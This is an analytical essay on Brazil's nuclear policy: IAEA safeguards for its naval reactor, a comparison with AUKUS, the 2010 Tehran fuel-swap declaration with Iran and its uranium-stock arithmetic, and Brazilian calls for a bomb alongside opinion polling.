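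The IAEA's *Propulsion nucléaire navale* (2024), the French text of its next report, GOV/INF/2024/13, records modest progress. The parties had met four more times. Brazil had provided updated design information on Labgene in September 2024, and inspectors had used a trial procedure to check the building against that information without seeing anything Brazil considers sensitive. Such checks are most useful before the reactor is finished, while inspectors can still see where pipes and doors lead. Brazil's naval nuclear regulator had meanwhile issued a partial construction licence.

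In November 2024, the parties still had not agreed on how inspectors would verify the fuel in Labgene or in the submarine. The IAEA wanted enough evidence to conclude that nobody had diverted the fuel, and had suggested technical ways to protect classified information about it. Once the parties settle the details, the director general will send the arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action". The phrase leaves room for dispute over whether the Board must approve the arrangement or can just take note of it.

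Used fuel poses another difficulty. Under Brazil's 2022 paper, it would go into a cooling pool and then into dry storage, "whereupon" it would return to standard safeguards. Read literally, this would keep fuel under special procedures for years after it was last used for propulsion, which is hard to reconcile with Article 13. The wording may just be imprecise, but spent fuel contains plutonium as well as unburned uranium, so the arrangement needs to specify exactly when standard safeguards resume. Brazil has no reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium and says it does not plan to build one.

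In the same paper, Brazil insisted that using Article 13 does not oblige it to sign an Additional Protocol. This seems legally correct, but the special procedures would be more convincing with a Protocol. Although inspectors could not see the fuel, they would have better means of looking for a secret plant that could enrich it further.

### Australia's shorter route

In September 2021 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership that would provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Brazil, which had been working on its own nuclear-powered submarine for 42 years, notified the IAEA three months later. The timing may not be a coincidence, although Brazil would have needed to start talks with the agency before fuelling Labgene anyway.

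| | Brazil | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 19 per cent uranium-235 | Weapons-grade uranium |
| Reactor | Brazilian design | Sealed units from the United States and United Kingdom |
| Refuelling | Probably needed | Not needed during the boat's life |
| Uranium enrichment at home | Yes | No |
| First boat due | 2038 | Early 2030s |
| Safeguards during use | Special procedures under Article 13 | Arrangement under Article 14 of its own agreement |
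| Additional Protocol | No | Yes |

It is not obvious which plan is riskier. Unlike Brazil's fuel, Australia's could go into a bomb without further enrichment. But Australia will receive its reactors welded shut, has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and would have to wreck a submarine to get at the material. Brazil will make, load and remove its own fuel, and it owns the plants that could enrich it further. Critics will object more to AUKUS if they worry about the material itself, and more to Brazil's plan if they worry about what a state can do without outside help.

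The nuclear-weapon states treat Brazil and Australia differently. The United States and the United Kingdom will give Australia some of their most closely guarded technology. In November 2025 the United States also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and agreed to work on sources of fuel. Australia and South Korea are both American allies facing China. China, with Russian support, has campaigned against AUKUS at the IAEA, arguing that it involves an illegitimate transfer of weapons material. Brazil has not received help on the American scale or faced a comparable campaign.

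Brazilians could easily take offence that Washington, which blocked their country's purchase of German centrifuges in the 1950s, is now providing complete naval reactors to Australia, a country with almost no nuclear industry. If Brazil were driven by status, one would expect it to resent the privileges of its equals above all, and to complain about this one. Yet the 2022 working paper never mentions Australia. It stresses what sets Brazil apart, such as low-enriched fuel, domestic technology, and naval sites that it describes as the only military facilities in the world under IAEA safeguards.

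Brazil had practical reasons for this restraint. A rule that stopped Australia would probably stop Brazil too, while any procedure the IAEA accepts for Australia will strengthen Brazil's case for similar treatment. Shashank Joshi, in an *Economist* article translated by a Brazilian defence site, described the two countries as competing to be the first in the southern hemisphere with a nuclear-powered submarine. Even if they are competing for status, their legal interests align, and Brazil's official paper reflects those interests.

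### A club of six

Lula stated the status motive most plainly during the August 2026 visit. According to RTP's *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos* (2026), he said it was important to finish the submarine so that Brazil would be one of the few countries, along with those that have seats on the Security Council, to produce one. Jornal de Brasília's *Lula defende submarino nuclear e diz que Brasil não pode ficar* (2026) also reports the comparison. Lusa's English-language report, *Brazil* (2026), says he added that the submarine mattered if Brazil was "to be respected in the world", and that a country of its size could not keep its head down.

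Brazilian officials seldom speak so openly about rank, but Rear-Admiral Sérgio Miranda, the navy's director of nuclear development, came close. He listed the six producers for Vasconcelos, then said that Brazil was the first country without nuclear weapons to build such a submarine. He was claiming a place for Brazil among the six, as well as a distinction that none of them has.

Lula had other reasons to talk like this in August. LatinNews' *Brazil's Lula backs nuclear submarine development* (2026) connects the visit to the October election, in which he was running on sovereignty and national industry. The United States had just designated Brazil's two largest criminal gangs as terrorist organisations, and his government feared military intervention might follow. In the same speech he said Brazil needed the strength to say no and should sell enriched uranium to the world. The speech therefore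 shows that status is one motive, alongside deterrence, exports and votes, but not that it is the main one.

The club is also less neat than Lula suggested. India has nuclear-powered submarines, but they have not won it a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons but no nuclear-powered submarines. The six producers all have large navies, large state budgets and decades of investment in reactors, and a country might want all of these without caring much about joining the club.

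Spending is better evidence than speeches of how much Brazilian governments have valued the submarine. Gonçalves puts Brazil's military spending in 2025 at US$23.9 billion. The nuclear programme's R$1.4 billion, in its best year, was about 1 per cent of that. Retired military personnel cost R$60.7 billion, more than forty times as much. A government that thought the submarine would make Brazil one of the world's leading nations could have found the money for it, but for most of the past four decades Brazilian governments did not.

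The navy's own interest better explains why the project is still alive. *O Programa Nuclear da Marinha e o Setor Nuclear* (Koga 2025), a slide presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, shows the programme starting in 1979, stopping in the 1990s and resuming in 2007. That pattern matches changes in funding rather than in Brazil's standing abroad. The justifications have changed as well. Protecting Brazil's giant deep-water oil discoveries may be a good reason for the submarine today, but it cannot be the original one, because Brazil announced them only in 2007, 28 years after the project began. Koga's closing argument to the deputies was about sovereignty, energy, industry, health and innovation, with no mention of an enemy or naval mission, as one would expect from an admiral who needs support from politicians with little interest in submarines.

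The navy could not sustain the programme alone. Joshi observes that it outlasted military and civilian governments of the left and right, but owes much of its survival to Lula. He revived it in 2007, reached the agreement with France the next year and was president again when funding rose in 2025. Status seems most useful for explaining Lula's enthusiasm, and perhaps why Brazil chose a nuclear submarine when the same money would buy several additional conventional ones.

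Industrial policy is also a credible reason for the programme. Companies received R$953 million of the 2025 funding, mainly for engineering services, according to Bahia Notícias' *Programa nuclear da Marinha lidera gasto militar brasileiro*. The navy's centrifuges also enrich fuel for Brazil's power stations. The employment figures are less reliable. At Aramar, the defence minister spoke of 63,000 jobs and the navy's commander of 60,000, direct and indirect, but the Defence Ministry's presentation lists 2,000 engineers on the nuclear programme. The job totals are about thirty times that number, which would require a very broad definition of an indirect job.

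Labgene may eventually help to distinguish these motives. When it runs, the navy will have its reactor, fuel plants and trained engineers, and industry will have most of its contracts and new skills. Only a finished submarine can patrol the oil fields or place Brazil among the countries that operate one. A government that cares mainly about industry or about keeping the navy content could stop at the prototype or delay the hull indefinitely, while one that wants sea denial or rank has to build the submarine. So far the evidence suggests that the work on land has priority. The navy told *Folha* that the R$1.4 billion of 2025 went on the fuel cycle, Labgene and the development of the reactor.

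## The 2010 Tehran Declaration

On 17 May 2010 the foreign ministers of Brazil, Turkey and Iran signed the Tehran Declaration, under which Iran would send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium to Turkey and receive fuel for a research reactor. The effort took months rather than decades, cost Brazil little money and brought its navy no benefit. The United States had backed much the same exchange seven months earlier, but it rejected this plan. On 18 May the five permanent members of the Security Council gave the other members a draft of new sanctions against Iran.

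### A reactor short of fuel

The United States supplied the small Tehran Research Reactor when the Shah ruled Iran. It makes isotopes for medicine, including a form of molybdenum used in cancer scans. Anthony (2010), in *The End of Deference*, notes that this isotope decays quickly, so a kit made in Iran would stay useful for longer than an imported one. A research reactor has a much smaller core than a power reactor, so it needs more highly enriched fuel to sustain the chain reaction and produce enough neutrons to make isotopes. Tehran's reactor uses fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent.

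Argentina supplied the last load of fuel, 116 kg, in the early 1990s. In June 2009 Iran asked the IAEA to help it buy more. Celso Amorim, Brazil's foreign minister, later told a Senate committee that Iran had wanted an ordinary purchase and that Western governments had turned it into a swap. He thought a simple sale would have left Iran with no reason or pretext to enrich uranium to 20 per cent itself (Senado Federal, *19ª Reunião Extraordinária da Comissão de Relações Exteriores e Defesa Nacional*, 2010). He may be right, but a sale would also have left Iran's whole stock of low-enriched uranium in the country, and other governments were worried about that stock.

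In October 2009 the Vienna Group, made up of France, Russia, the United States and the IAEA, offered the swap. Iran would ship out 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium in one batch by the end of the year. Russia would enrich it further and France would turn it into about 120 kg of fuel. Ten kilograms for one was a better bargain than it sounds. Iran kept its uranium as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that is about two-thirds uranium by weight, and roughly 3.5 per cent of that uranium was uranium-235. The 1,200 kg therefore contained

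1,200 × 0.676 × 0.035 ≈ 28 kg

of uranium-235, while 120 kg of uranium at 19.75 per cent contains about 24 kg. Iran would have got most of the valuable isotope back, in finished fuel that is hard to turn into material for a bomb.

Iran's negotiators accepted the offer subject to approval in Tehran, which never came. The opposition leader Mir-Hossein Mousavi called the deal a capitulation, and Iranian officials said they feared losing the uranium and never receiving the fuel. They asked to exchange small batches, or to make the whole exchange at once on Iranian soil. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed that Turkey hold the uranium as a guarantee, but Iran did not take up that offer.

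### How Brazil became the mediator

Amorim traced Brazil's role to July 2009, when President Obama asked Lula at a summit in L'Aquila, Italy, to help draw Iran into talks. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, visited Brazil that November. Amorim thought Ahmadinejad would have preferred a friendly reception without awkward subjects, but Lula raised the nuclear programme and they discussed it for almost three hours.

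In December Amorim flew to Iran and asked Ahmadinejad to wait two months before enriching uranium to 20 per cent. By Amorim's account, Ahmadinejad agreed but publicly presented the delay as an ultimatum to the West, because he could not risk looking weak at home. Amorim is almost the only source for this, though he recalled an Iranian newspaper saying that the ultimatum was really a concession to a neutral country.

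Brazil joined the Security Council as an elected member in January 2010, a year after Turkey, whose prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, was making a similar effort with Iran. Erdoğan and Lula met Obama in Washington in April, and Obama set out his views in a letter to Lula on 20 April. About two weeks before Lula travelled to Tehran, Iran was still offering only 1,000 kg and insisting on an exchange inside the country. Crail reports in *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran* that Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, put the chance of success at 30 per cent and Lula at 99. After some 18 hours of negotiation, Iran gave way on both the amount and the location.

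Amorim said Iran had accepted from Brazil and Turkey what it had refused from the nuclear powers because the two countries spoke to it as an equal. Hillary Clinton, the American secretary of state, said Iran had agreed only because new sanctions were imminent. The timing supports Clinton's explanation, but Iran could have made its concession to someone else, so its choice of Brazil and Turkey gives some support to Amorim's.

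### Obama's letter and the declaration

The official text, the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (2010), has ten clauses. In *President Obama Should Be Honest About the Iran-Turkey-Brazil Nuclear Deal*, Leverett and Leverett (2010) compared long passages of Obama's letter with the declaration and accused his administration of bad faith.

| | Obama's letter, 20 April | Declaration, 17 May |
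|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 1,200 kg leaves Iran | 1,200 kg leaves Iran |
| Place | Turkey, in escrow | Turkey, as Iranian property, with Iranian and IAEA observers allowed |
| Timing | Uranium leaves at the outset; making the fuel takes a year | Iran ready to send uranium within a month; 120 kg of fuel due within a year |
| Return of the uranium | If the fuel does not arrive | At Iran's request, if the declaration's provisions "are not respected" |
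| Channel | Official commitment to the IAEA | Written notice to the IAEA within seven days |
| Enrichment in Iran | Notes that Iran is defying the Security Council, but accepts a swap anyway | Affirms a right to enrich for peaceful purposes |
| Enrichment to 20 per cent | No mention | No mention |
| Sanctions | Will go ahead, with the door open to talks | Calls for avoiding measures that would jeopardise Iran's rights |

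Brazil obtained what Obama had asked for on quantity, place, timing and channel, but the terms for returning the uranium were looser than those he had accepted. Obama had accepted that Iran should get it back if the fuel never came. The declaration would have let Iran reclaim it if anyone failed to respect any provision, and one provision concerned measures that would harm Iran's rights. Iran could have argued that new sanctions broke that provision and asked Turkey to return the uranium.

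The difference over sanctions is clearer. Lula had good reason to think these terms would satisfy Washington as a fuel swap, but nothing in the letter suggested they would stop the sanctions, because Obama had told him they would not.

### What 1,200 kg was worth by May

Iran kept enriching uranium during the negotiations, so the same 1,200 kg became a smaller share of its stock. The IAEA verified in an inventory check that Iran had produced 1,808 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride by 22 November 2009. Iran estimated that it had produced another 257 kg by 29 January 2010. A later IAEA report (2010) put the total at 2,427 kg on 1 May. Amorim told the senators that the figure for October 2009 was 1,763 kg.

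| | Total produced (kg) | Share covered by 1,200 kg | Left in Iran (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | 1,763 | 68 per cent | 563 |
| 29 January 2010 | 2,065 | 58 per cent | 865 |
| 1 May 2010 | 2,427 | 49 per cent | 1,227 |

Anthony and others put the October share at about 75 per cent, using a lower estimate of the stock.

The last column mattered most to Western governments. Crail reports that 1,200 kg of Iran's low-enriched uranium would make about one bomb if enriched further. By that figure, Iran would have had less than half a bomb's worth left after the October swap and a full bomb's worth after the May swap. Amorim told the senators that even a crude bomb needed at least 2,000 kg, a figure he attributed partly to foreign intelligence services. If he was right, neither swap would have left Iran with enough for a bomb.

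The two figures may reflect different assumptions about waste. The 1,227 kg contained about 829 kg of uranium. If Iran enriched it to 90 per cent and left a residue at 0.7 per cent, it would obtain

829 × (3.5 − 0.7) / (90 − 0.7) ≈ 26 kg,

which is close to the amount the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. With a residue at 2 per cent it would obtain only about 14 kg. An efficient operator could therefore have come close to a bomb with what remained, and a hurried or clumsy one could not.

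The American complaint that the deal came too late is weaker than these percentages suggest. Suppose that Iran had shipped 1,200 kg at the end of 2009 and carried on enriching at the same pace. On 1 May 2010 it would have held

2,427 − 1,200 = 1,227 kg,

exactly what the declaration would have left it. ISIS's *IAEA Iran Report*, from an American research institute that tracks nuclear programmes, puts Iran's output at about 120 kg a month, so either swap would have set the stock back by ten months. The delay cost the Vienna Group the winter of 2009–10, when Iran would have had too little uranium for a bomb and negotiators could have used the time to seek a lasting limit. By May they could still have bought time, but from a worse starting point.

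### Enrichment to nearly 20 per cent

The other change since October was more serious. In February 2010 Iran began enriching some of its uranium to nearly 20 per cent, saying that it had to make the reactor's fuel itself. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) records that it prepared about 10 kg of low-enriched material for the purpose. By early April it had 5.7 kg of product, and a diplomat quoted by Space Daily estimated output at around 100 grams a day. At that rate, making the 120 kg in the swap would take at least

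120 / 0.1 = 1,200 days,

or more than three years, and the reactor was due to run out of fuel in 2010. Iran also could not yet make the fuel plates. The work was therefore of little use for keeping the reactor going, although it gave Iran practice and something to bargain with.

Enriching uranium to 20 per cent also brought Iran closer to weapons-grade material than the small quantities suggest, because this step takes most of the work needed to get from 3.5 per cent to weapons grade.

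Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in February that this enrichment would stop if foreigners supplied the fuel. On the day of the declaration he said that it would continue and had nothing to do with the swap. According to Diehl, an analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, this surprised Brazilian officials. About two weeks later Iran's foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, suggested that a successful swap would make the enrichment unnecessary.

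The United States had a strong objection. The fuel was meant to remove Iran's stated reason for enriching to 20 per cent, but Iran was proposing to take the fuel and keep enriching. Amorim replied that the swap was a way to build confidence and that the parties could deal with everything else afterwards. ElBaradei agreed, and blamed six wasted years on the insistence on getting everything before starting to negotiate.

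### Three weeks to Resolution 1929

The sanctions were almost ready before Lula reached Tehran. At a seminar recorded in the Wilson Center's *A Reflection on the May 2010 Brazil-Turkey Nuclear Initiative Toward Iran* (2011), Trita Parsi, president of the National Iranian American Council, said that the Obama administration had won Chinese and Russian support for sanctions only two days before Lula's trip, without Brazil or Turkey knowing. Washington had worked for months to get that support, so it had a strong reason not to reopen the issue.

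Other governments responded more warmly at first. Iran Watch's *French President Nicolas Sarkozy Remarks on Iranian Nuclear Fuel Swap Deal* (2010) records Sarkozy offering Lula full support on 18 May and promising to consider Iran's letter to the IAEA with an open mind. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, welcomed the declaration. Iran sent the letter on 24 May, within the declaration's seven-day deadline.

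France, Russia and the United States delivered their objections on 9 June. The same day, before Iran could answer them, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1929 by 12 votes to 2, with Brazil and Turkey against and Lebanon abstaining. The resolution acknowledged the Brazilian and Turkish effort, but again required Iran to suspend all enrichment and tightened restrictions on its arms trade, missiles and banks. Peace News dismissed the sanctions as almost pointless because they did not restrict Iran's oil and gas exports. American officials thought they were more useful, as a legal basis for allies to impose tougher measures of their own, which the European Union soon did.

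Amorim said Brazil had to vote against the resolution, rather than abstain, to avoid losing credibility. Lula promised that Brazil would obey the sanctions anyway. He was particularly disappointed by Gabon and Nigeria, which had received Brazilian investment and debt relief but still voted in favour. Investment and debt relief had also failed to win Brazil a permanent seat on the Security Council.

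By then Obama's letter was public. Peace News reports that an angry Lula released it, while Rossi, a columnist for *Folha*, credited his newspaper. Media Vigil's *Obama admin. dismisses leak of Obama letter on Iran fuel deal* (2010), a copy of a Politico report, describes a leak to a Brazilian website and reports that the White House called the leak selective. Amorim relied on the letter throughout his Senate hearing on 1 June, and a senator from Lula's party read part of it aloud.

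On 19 June Amorim announced that Brazil would stop taking an active part in the dispute. He complained that Brazil had suffered for doing what everybody had called helpful, and that some people "could not take 'yes' for an answer".

### Encouraged or mistaken

Amorim says Brazil followed a script that the American president had just confirmed in a letter. When an American official said that people should put the letter in context, Amorim answered that a presidential letter should be taken literally, especially one only a few weeks old. At a panel summarised in NIAC's *The Turkey-Brazil-Iran Deal, One Year Later* (2011), Matias Spektor said Lula had come to believe he was pursuing diplomacy on behalf of the United States.

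American officials answered that Obama had never meant his letter to Lula to set out a full position, because nobody had asked Brazil and Turkey to negotiate for the Vienna Group. He had also warned Lula that Iran might not be acting in good faith. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, accused Brazil and Turkey of helping Iran create an illusion of progress. On this view, Lula mistook a polite and rather ambiguous letter for a mandate to negotiate.

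The American argument about the quantity of uranium fails. On a conference call with Rossi, an official said that 1,200 kg had been enough in October but that by May Iran needed to send much more. Rossi pointed out that Obama had still named 1,200 kg in his April letter. At about 4 kg a day, Iran had made some 2,380 kg by the date of the letter, so Obama was asking for about half the stock when he called removing that amount fundamentally important. Iran had also been enriching to 20 per cent for ten weeks by then. Washington therefore already knew the facts behind both of its main objections when Obama wrote.

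But Brazil had more warning than it first admitted. On 22 May Amorim said that nobody had told Brazil to forget the deal unless Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent. Ten days later he told the senators that Clinton had raised both that enrichment and the size of Iran's uranium stock before the trip. He said he had pointed out that Obama's letter mentioned neither, and she had not replied. His two statements are compatible, since Clinton could have raised the enrichment as a concern without making an end to it a condition of the deal, but Brazil clearly knew that the subject mattered. According to American officials, Brazil's ambassador to the UN had asked Mottaki about the enrichment over dinner on 7 May.

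Amorim later wrote that both Obama and Clinton had expected Lula to fail. This probably best explains why the White House's letter repeated an old offer that Iran had already refused, without updating the terms. Brazil understood the terms correctly but overestimated how much Washington still wanted them.

*Brazil, the United States and the Tehran Declaration* (Oliveira and Santos, 2018) goes further and attributes the rejection to American unwillingness to share power with rising countries. Much of its evidence comes from leaked embassy cables, in which American diplomats called Brazil's Middle East policy clumsy and its understanding of the region poor. The cables show that these diplomats did not consider Brazil fit to handle such a problem, but not that this caused the rejection, and most of them predate the declaration by a year or more. The fragile agreement with Russia and China gave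 Washington enough reason to refuse the deal, whoever had brought it. Craig Kelly, a former American ambassador, said at the Wilson Center seminar that the United States shared Brazil's goal and disagreed only about tactics.

### Brazil's own stake in Iran's claim

Monica Herz, a Brazilian scholar of international relations, gave a different explanation at the same seminar. She said Brazil felt a "sense of identity" with Iran over technological autonomy and equal sovereignty. Her explanation fits the declaration's opening clause, which affirms every NPT member's right to the full fuel cycle, including enrichment, "without discrimination". It also fits Lula's remark that he wanted for Iran what he wanted for Brazil, and Brazil's defence of its own enrichment rights.

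In this clause, Brazil and Turkey, both members of the Security Council at the time, endorsed Iran's right to enrich uranium without mentioning the four Council resolutions that had demanded it suspend enrichment. The Council had made that demand because Iran had concealed facilities from inspectors and not answered their questions. Governments that considered the right conditional on good behaviour found the clause one of the most objectionable parts of the text. Brazil had a reason to resist their view, since any rule that made enrichment depend on other states' trust might one day apply to its own plant at Resende.

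Herz's explanation accounts well for the wording and for Brazil's reluctance to press Iran over enrichment. It explains less well why Brazil chose to mediate. Like Brazil, Egypt and South Africa abstained when the IAEA's board criticised Iran in November 2009, but neither sent its president to Tehran to negotiate a swap.

Trade was another motive. Diehl reports that Brazil's exports to Iran were worth about $1.2 billion, that more than 80 businesspeople accompanied a minister to Tehran in April 2010, and that Lula announced $1 billion in credit over five years for Iranian purchases of Brazilian food. Sanctions threatened this trade, but Iran bought less than 1 per cent of Brazil's exports, and a quarrel with the United States put far more at risk. Petrobras, mindful of its American interests, said it had no plans to sell Iran ethanol.

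### Later claims of vindication

Rousseff moved away from Lula's Iran policy before she took office. A torture victim, she said Brazil had made a mistake by abstaining in a UN vote after an Iranian court sentenced a woman to death by stoning.

In July 2015 Iran reached a full agreement with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany. Iran could keep enriching uranium but had to cut its low-enriched stock to 300 kg. That December it shipped about 11 tonnes to Russia, roughly nine times what Brazil and Turkey had arranged to move in 2010. Amorim defended the 2010 deal in a memoir published in English in 2017. His impression, which is hard to check, was that Clinton, unlike Obama, had feared that Brazil and Turkey might succeed.

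The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gives some support to both Brazil and its critics. It allowed Iran to enrich uranium, as Brazil had urged, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium had grown severalfold while the great powers held out for better terms. But the terms they obtained were much better, and Iran accepted them after years of sanctions that Brazil had called useless. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which Brazil still refuses to do.

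The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Brazil condemned the attacks as violations of Iran's sovereignty and international law, and condemned the two countries' renewed attacks in 2026. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's 2010 Iran deal* recalled the declaration shortly before Brazil hosted the July 2025 summit of the BRICS group, which Iran had joined the year before. The leaders at the summit criticised the June strikes without naming Israel or the United States. Amorim was by then Lula's chief foreign policy adviser, but Brazil criticised the war without having a mediating role comparable to its role in 2010.

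### Mediation as a route to status

Status explains Brazil's part in the declaration better than it explains Turkey's. Turkey borders Iran and would suffer from an Iranian bomb or a war to prevent one, whereas Brazil, on another continent, had no such exposure. The day after the signing, Lula's foreign policy adviser, Marco Aurélio Garcia, said Brazil hoped that it and Turkey could join the permanent five plus Germany, the small and visible group negotiating with Iran.

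Giving up its nuclear weapons programme had helped Brazil negotiate with Iran, though it had not helped Brazil's campaign for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Spektor said that Brazilians believed they could win Iran's trust because they had given up the programme. Lula similarly said that countries with nuclear weapons find it harder to ask others not to build them.

At the Senate hearing, calls for equality were hard to separate from the desire for higher rank. Senator Roberto Cavalcanti compared the nuclear order to a Senate in which only some members carried guns, and Amorim said he entirely agreed. Senator Geraldo Mesquita Júnior, who had little praise for Lula's domestic record, was comforted to see Brazil shed what he called the complex of a colonised people. Senator Pedro Simon thought the great powers feared the precedent of "a certain Brazil" settling their affairs.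 All three senators resented Brazil's exclusion from the group of countries that makes the decisions, whether or not they wanted Brazil to join it.

Opinion within Brazil was divided. Rubens Barbosa, a former ambassador to Washington, argued that the foreign ministry had misjudged China and Russia and damaged Brazil's chances of a permanent seat. The first criticism is fair, because Brazil treated friendly words from Moscow and Paris as support, and both governments voted for the sanctions. The second is hard to prove, because Brazil's chances of a seat were already poor.

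Brazil's main difficulty was that it could not deliver what Iran had been promised. It had no fuel to supply and no power to block sanctions, so the deal needed the consent of governments that had just settled on another policy. Brazil also wanted recognition from those same governments. A mediator in that position gains standing only if the powerful side welcomes the result, and Brazil made that welcome less likely by presenting the deal as a success where the great powers had failed.

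Oman later mediated in the same dispute without asking to join the negotiations. It hosted secret talks between American and Iranian officials in 2012 and 2013, which helped prepare the 2015 agreement. Both governments valued its help, but nobody began to treat Oman as a great power. Brazil might therefore not have gained the rank it wanted even if Washington had accepted the swap.

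## Calls for a Brazilian bomb and why renunciation has held

Lula believed that renouncing nuclear weapons had made Iran's government willing to listen to Brazil. A few Brazilian politicians have argued instead that the great powers will never respect a country without the bomb. They have not changed policy, but they speak about international status much more openly than Brazil's diplomats do.

### The case for a bomb

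Enéas Carneiro, a doctor who founded the small nationalist party Prona, ran for president three times. Gallas (2026), in *Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?*, quotes a campaign advert in which Enéas said that five countries monopolised nuclear power and imposed on the others the "humiliation" of signing non-proliferation treaties. He wanted a bomb so that nobody would do to Brazil what the United States did to Japan in 1945. Gallas dates the advert to 1994, while Silva and Kawaguti (2026), in *Bomba, urânio e submarino nuclear*, place his call for a bomb in the campaign of 1998, the year Brazil joined the NPT. They trace the idea to the engineer José Walter Bautista Vidal, who believed that a cartel of states kept nuclear weapons from developing countries and that Brazil would come of age by building one.

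In September 2009 José Alencar, Lula's vice-president and a former defence minister, told journalists that a nuclear weapon would make Brazil more respectable. He mentioned its long land borders and offshore oil, and gave Pakistan as an example of a poor country that was listened to because it had the bomb. The government did not adopt his personal view, and eight months later Lula visited Tehran as the leader of a country that had renounced nuclear weapons.

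Eduardo Bolsonaro, a son of President Jair Bolsonaro, chaired the lower house's foreign affairs committee in 2019. Terra's *O Brasil tem bomba nuclear?* (2026) reports that he defended nuclear weapons that year as a guarantee of peace and sovereignty. He also thought that Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, would take a better-armed Brazil more seriously.

Renan Santos, the candidate of the right-wing party Missão, revived the argument in the 2026 presidential campaign. On 11 August he told CNN Brasil that Brazil needed a nuclear weapon for deterrence and would otherwise be an "eternal adolescent" in geopolitics. Two weeks later, he said on TV Globo that Brazil needed one if it wanted to sit down with the United States, Russia, India and China. *Renan defende arma nuclear por "soberania" e contra "cobiça" sobre o Brasil* (Penteado and Moreira, 2026) reports that he also wanted to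 protect Brazil's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, from foreign greed. He was unconcerned about breaking the NPT or the rules of ABACC. Without the bomb, he said, Brazil would remain the "eternal Zé Carioca", the cheerful parrot that Disney created in the 1940s as Donald Duck's Brazilian friend.

Santos was more cautious about dates, telling TV Globo that Brazil could not have nuclear weapons within ten years and was not yet able to do the research. Silva and Kawaguti found that his written programme never directly mentions a bomb. His party colleague Kim Kataguiri had gone further in October 2025 by proposing a constitutional amendment to revoke the decrees that brought the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco into Brazilian law. The president and Congress could then authorise a weapon.

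These four politicians named different dangers: an attack like Hiroshima, threats to Brazil's oil, Maduro's Venezuela and foreign greed for minerals. All of them also thought the bomb would bring respect. If they were mainly responding to a threat, they would probably agree more on where it came from. But most of these remarks came from campaigns and interviews, where talking about respect commits a politician to little, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would do in government.

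On 5 September 2025 Alexandre Silveira, Lula's minister of mines and energy, spoke of a long-term need to expand Brazil's nuclear capabilities for military purposes, according to the defence news site Zona Militar. Army Recognition interpreted his remarks in the headline *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons*. Days later his ministry called him a pacifist and said that the constitution allowed only peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

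### Votes and opinion polls

Santos came fourth in the first round on 4 October, with 2,675,887 votes or 2.24 per cent of valid votes, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Com Flávio e Lula no 2º turno, veja quantos votos cada candidato* (2026). Enéas had also come fourth in 1998, with 2.14 per cent. Neither result measures support for a bomb, since people choose candidates for many reasons. Enéas won more votes than any other federal deputy in 2002, but this did not advance the case for a bomb.

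Flávio Bolsonaro, Eduardo's brother, led the first round with 47.03 per cent to Lula's 45.16 per cent. Lula won the run-off on 25 October with 64,256,232 votes, the most any Brazilian presidential candidate has received (Silva, *Lula Sets Brazil Vote Record, 64.3 Million*, 2026). Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled (PBS News, *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results*, 2026). Gallas found that Santos was the only candidate who explicitly proposed nuclear weapons, so the run-off was not a referendum on them.

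Opinion research finds much more sympathy for a bomb than these votes suggest. *Public Support for Nuclear Proliferation* (Spektor, Fasolin and Camargo, 2022) reports an experiment within a national survey. The polling firm Datafolha asked more than 2,000 Brazilians what they thought of Brazil acquiring or building an atomic bomb, and gave different groups different descriptions of the country's security. FGV, the Brazilian institution that ran the study, gives the results in *Research reveals that, in the case of a serious military threat* (2024).

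| Situation described | In favour of a bomb |
|---|---|
| No particular threat | 25 per cent |
| Threat from a very powerful foreign country | 47 per cent |
| The same threat, with a US promise of protection | 27 per cent |

If each group had about 500 people, the margin of error for each figure would be roughly four percentage points. The rise from 25 to 47 per cent is therefore much too large to be due to chance, while the difference between 25 and 27 could easily be. The American promise reduced support whether or not it was credible. The researchers did not name the hostile country, so that feelings about a particular government would not affect the answers.

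The study tested how fear affects support for a bomb, but not how people would respond to being told that foreigners looked down on Brazil, so it cannot show how much a status grievance would add to that support. It does show that opposition to the bomb depends on circumstances. Spektor warned that organised minorities could exploit this.

Those circumstances may have worsened. In January 2026, American forces seized Maduro in Venezuela. The polling institute Genial/Quaest then asked Brazilians, "are you afraid that something similar could happen in Brazil soon?" *A survey reveals that 58% of the Brazilian population fears*, published by teleSUR, a broadcaster founded by Venezuela's government, reports that 58 per cent said yes, as did 57 per cent of Jair Bolsonaro's supporters. An American promise of protection would not help much if the United States were the threat. However, 46 per cent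 of respondents thought the operation was justified, so many Brazilians who fear American power may not regard the United States as an enemy.

### What governments have done

No government since 1990 has tried to reverse the renunciation. Jair Bolsonaro's government, which might have seemed the most likely to try, presented nuclear power to the IAEA's General Conference in 2019 as a pillar of sustainable development. The navy gained more control over the nuclear sector during his presidency, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil's Nuclear Posture Under Bolsonaro*, but its aim was to build a nuclear-powered submarine.

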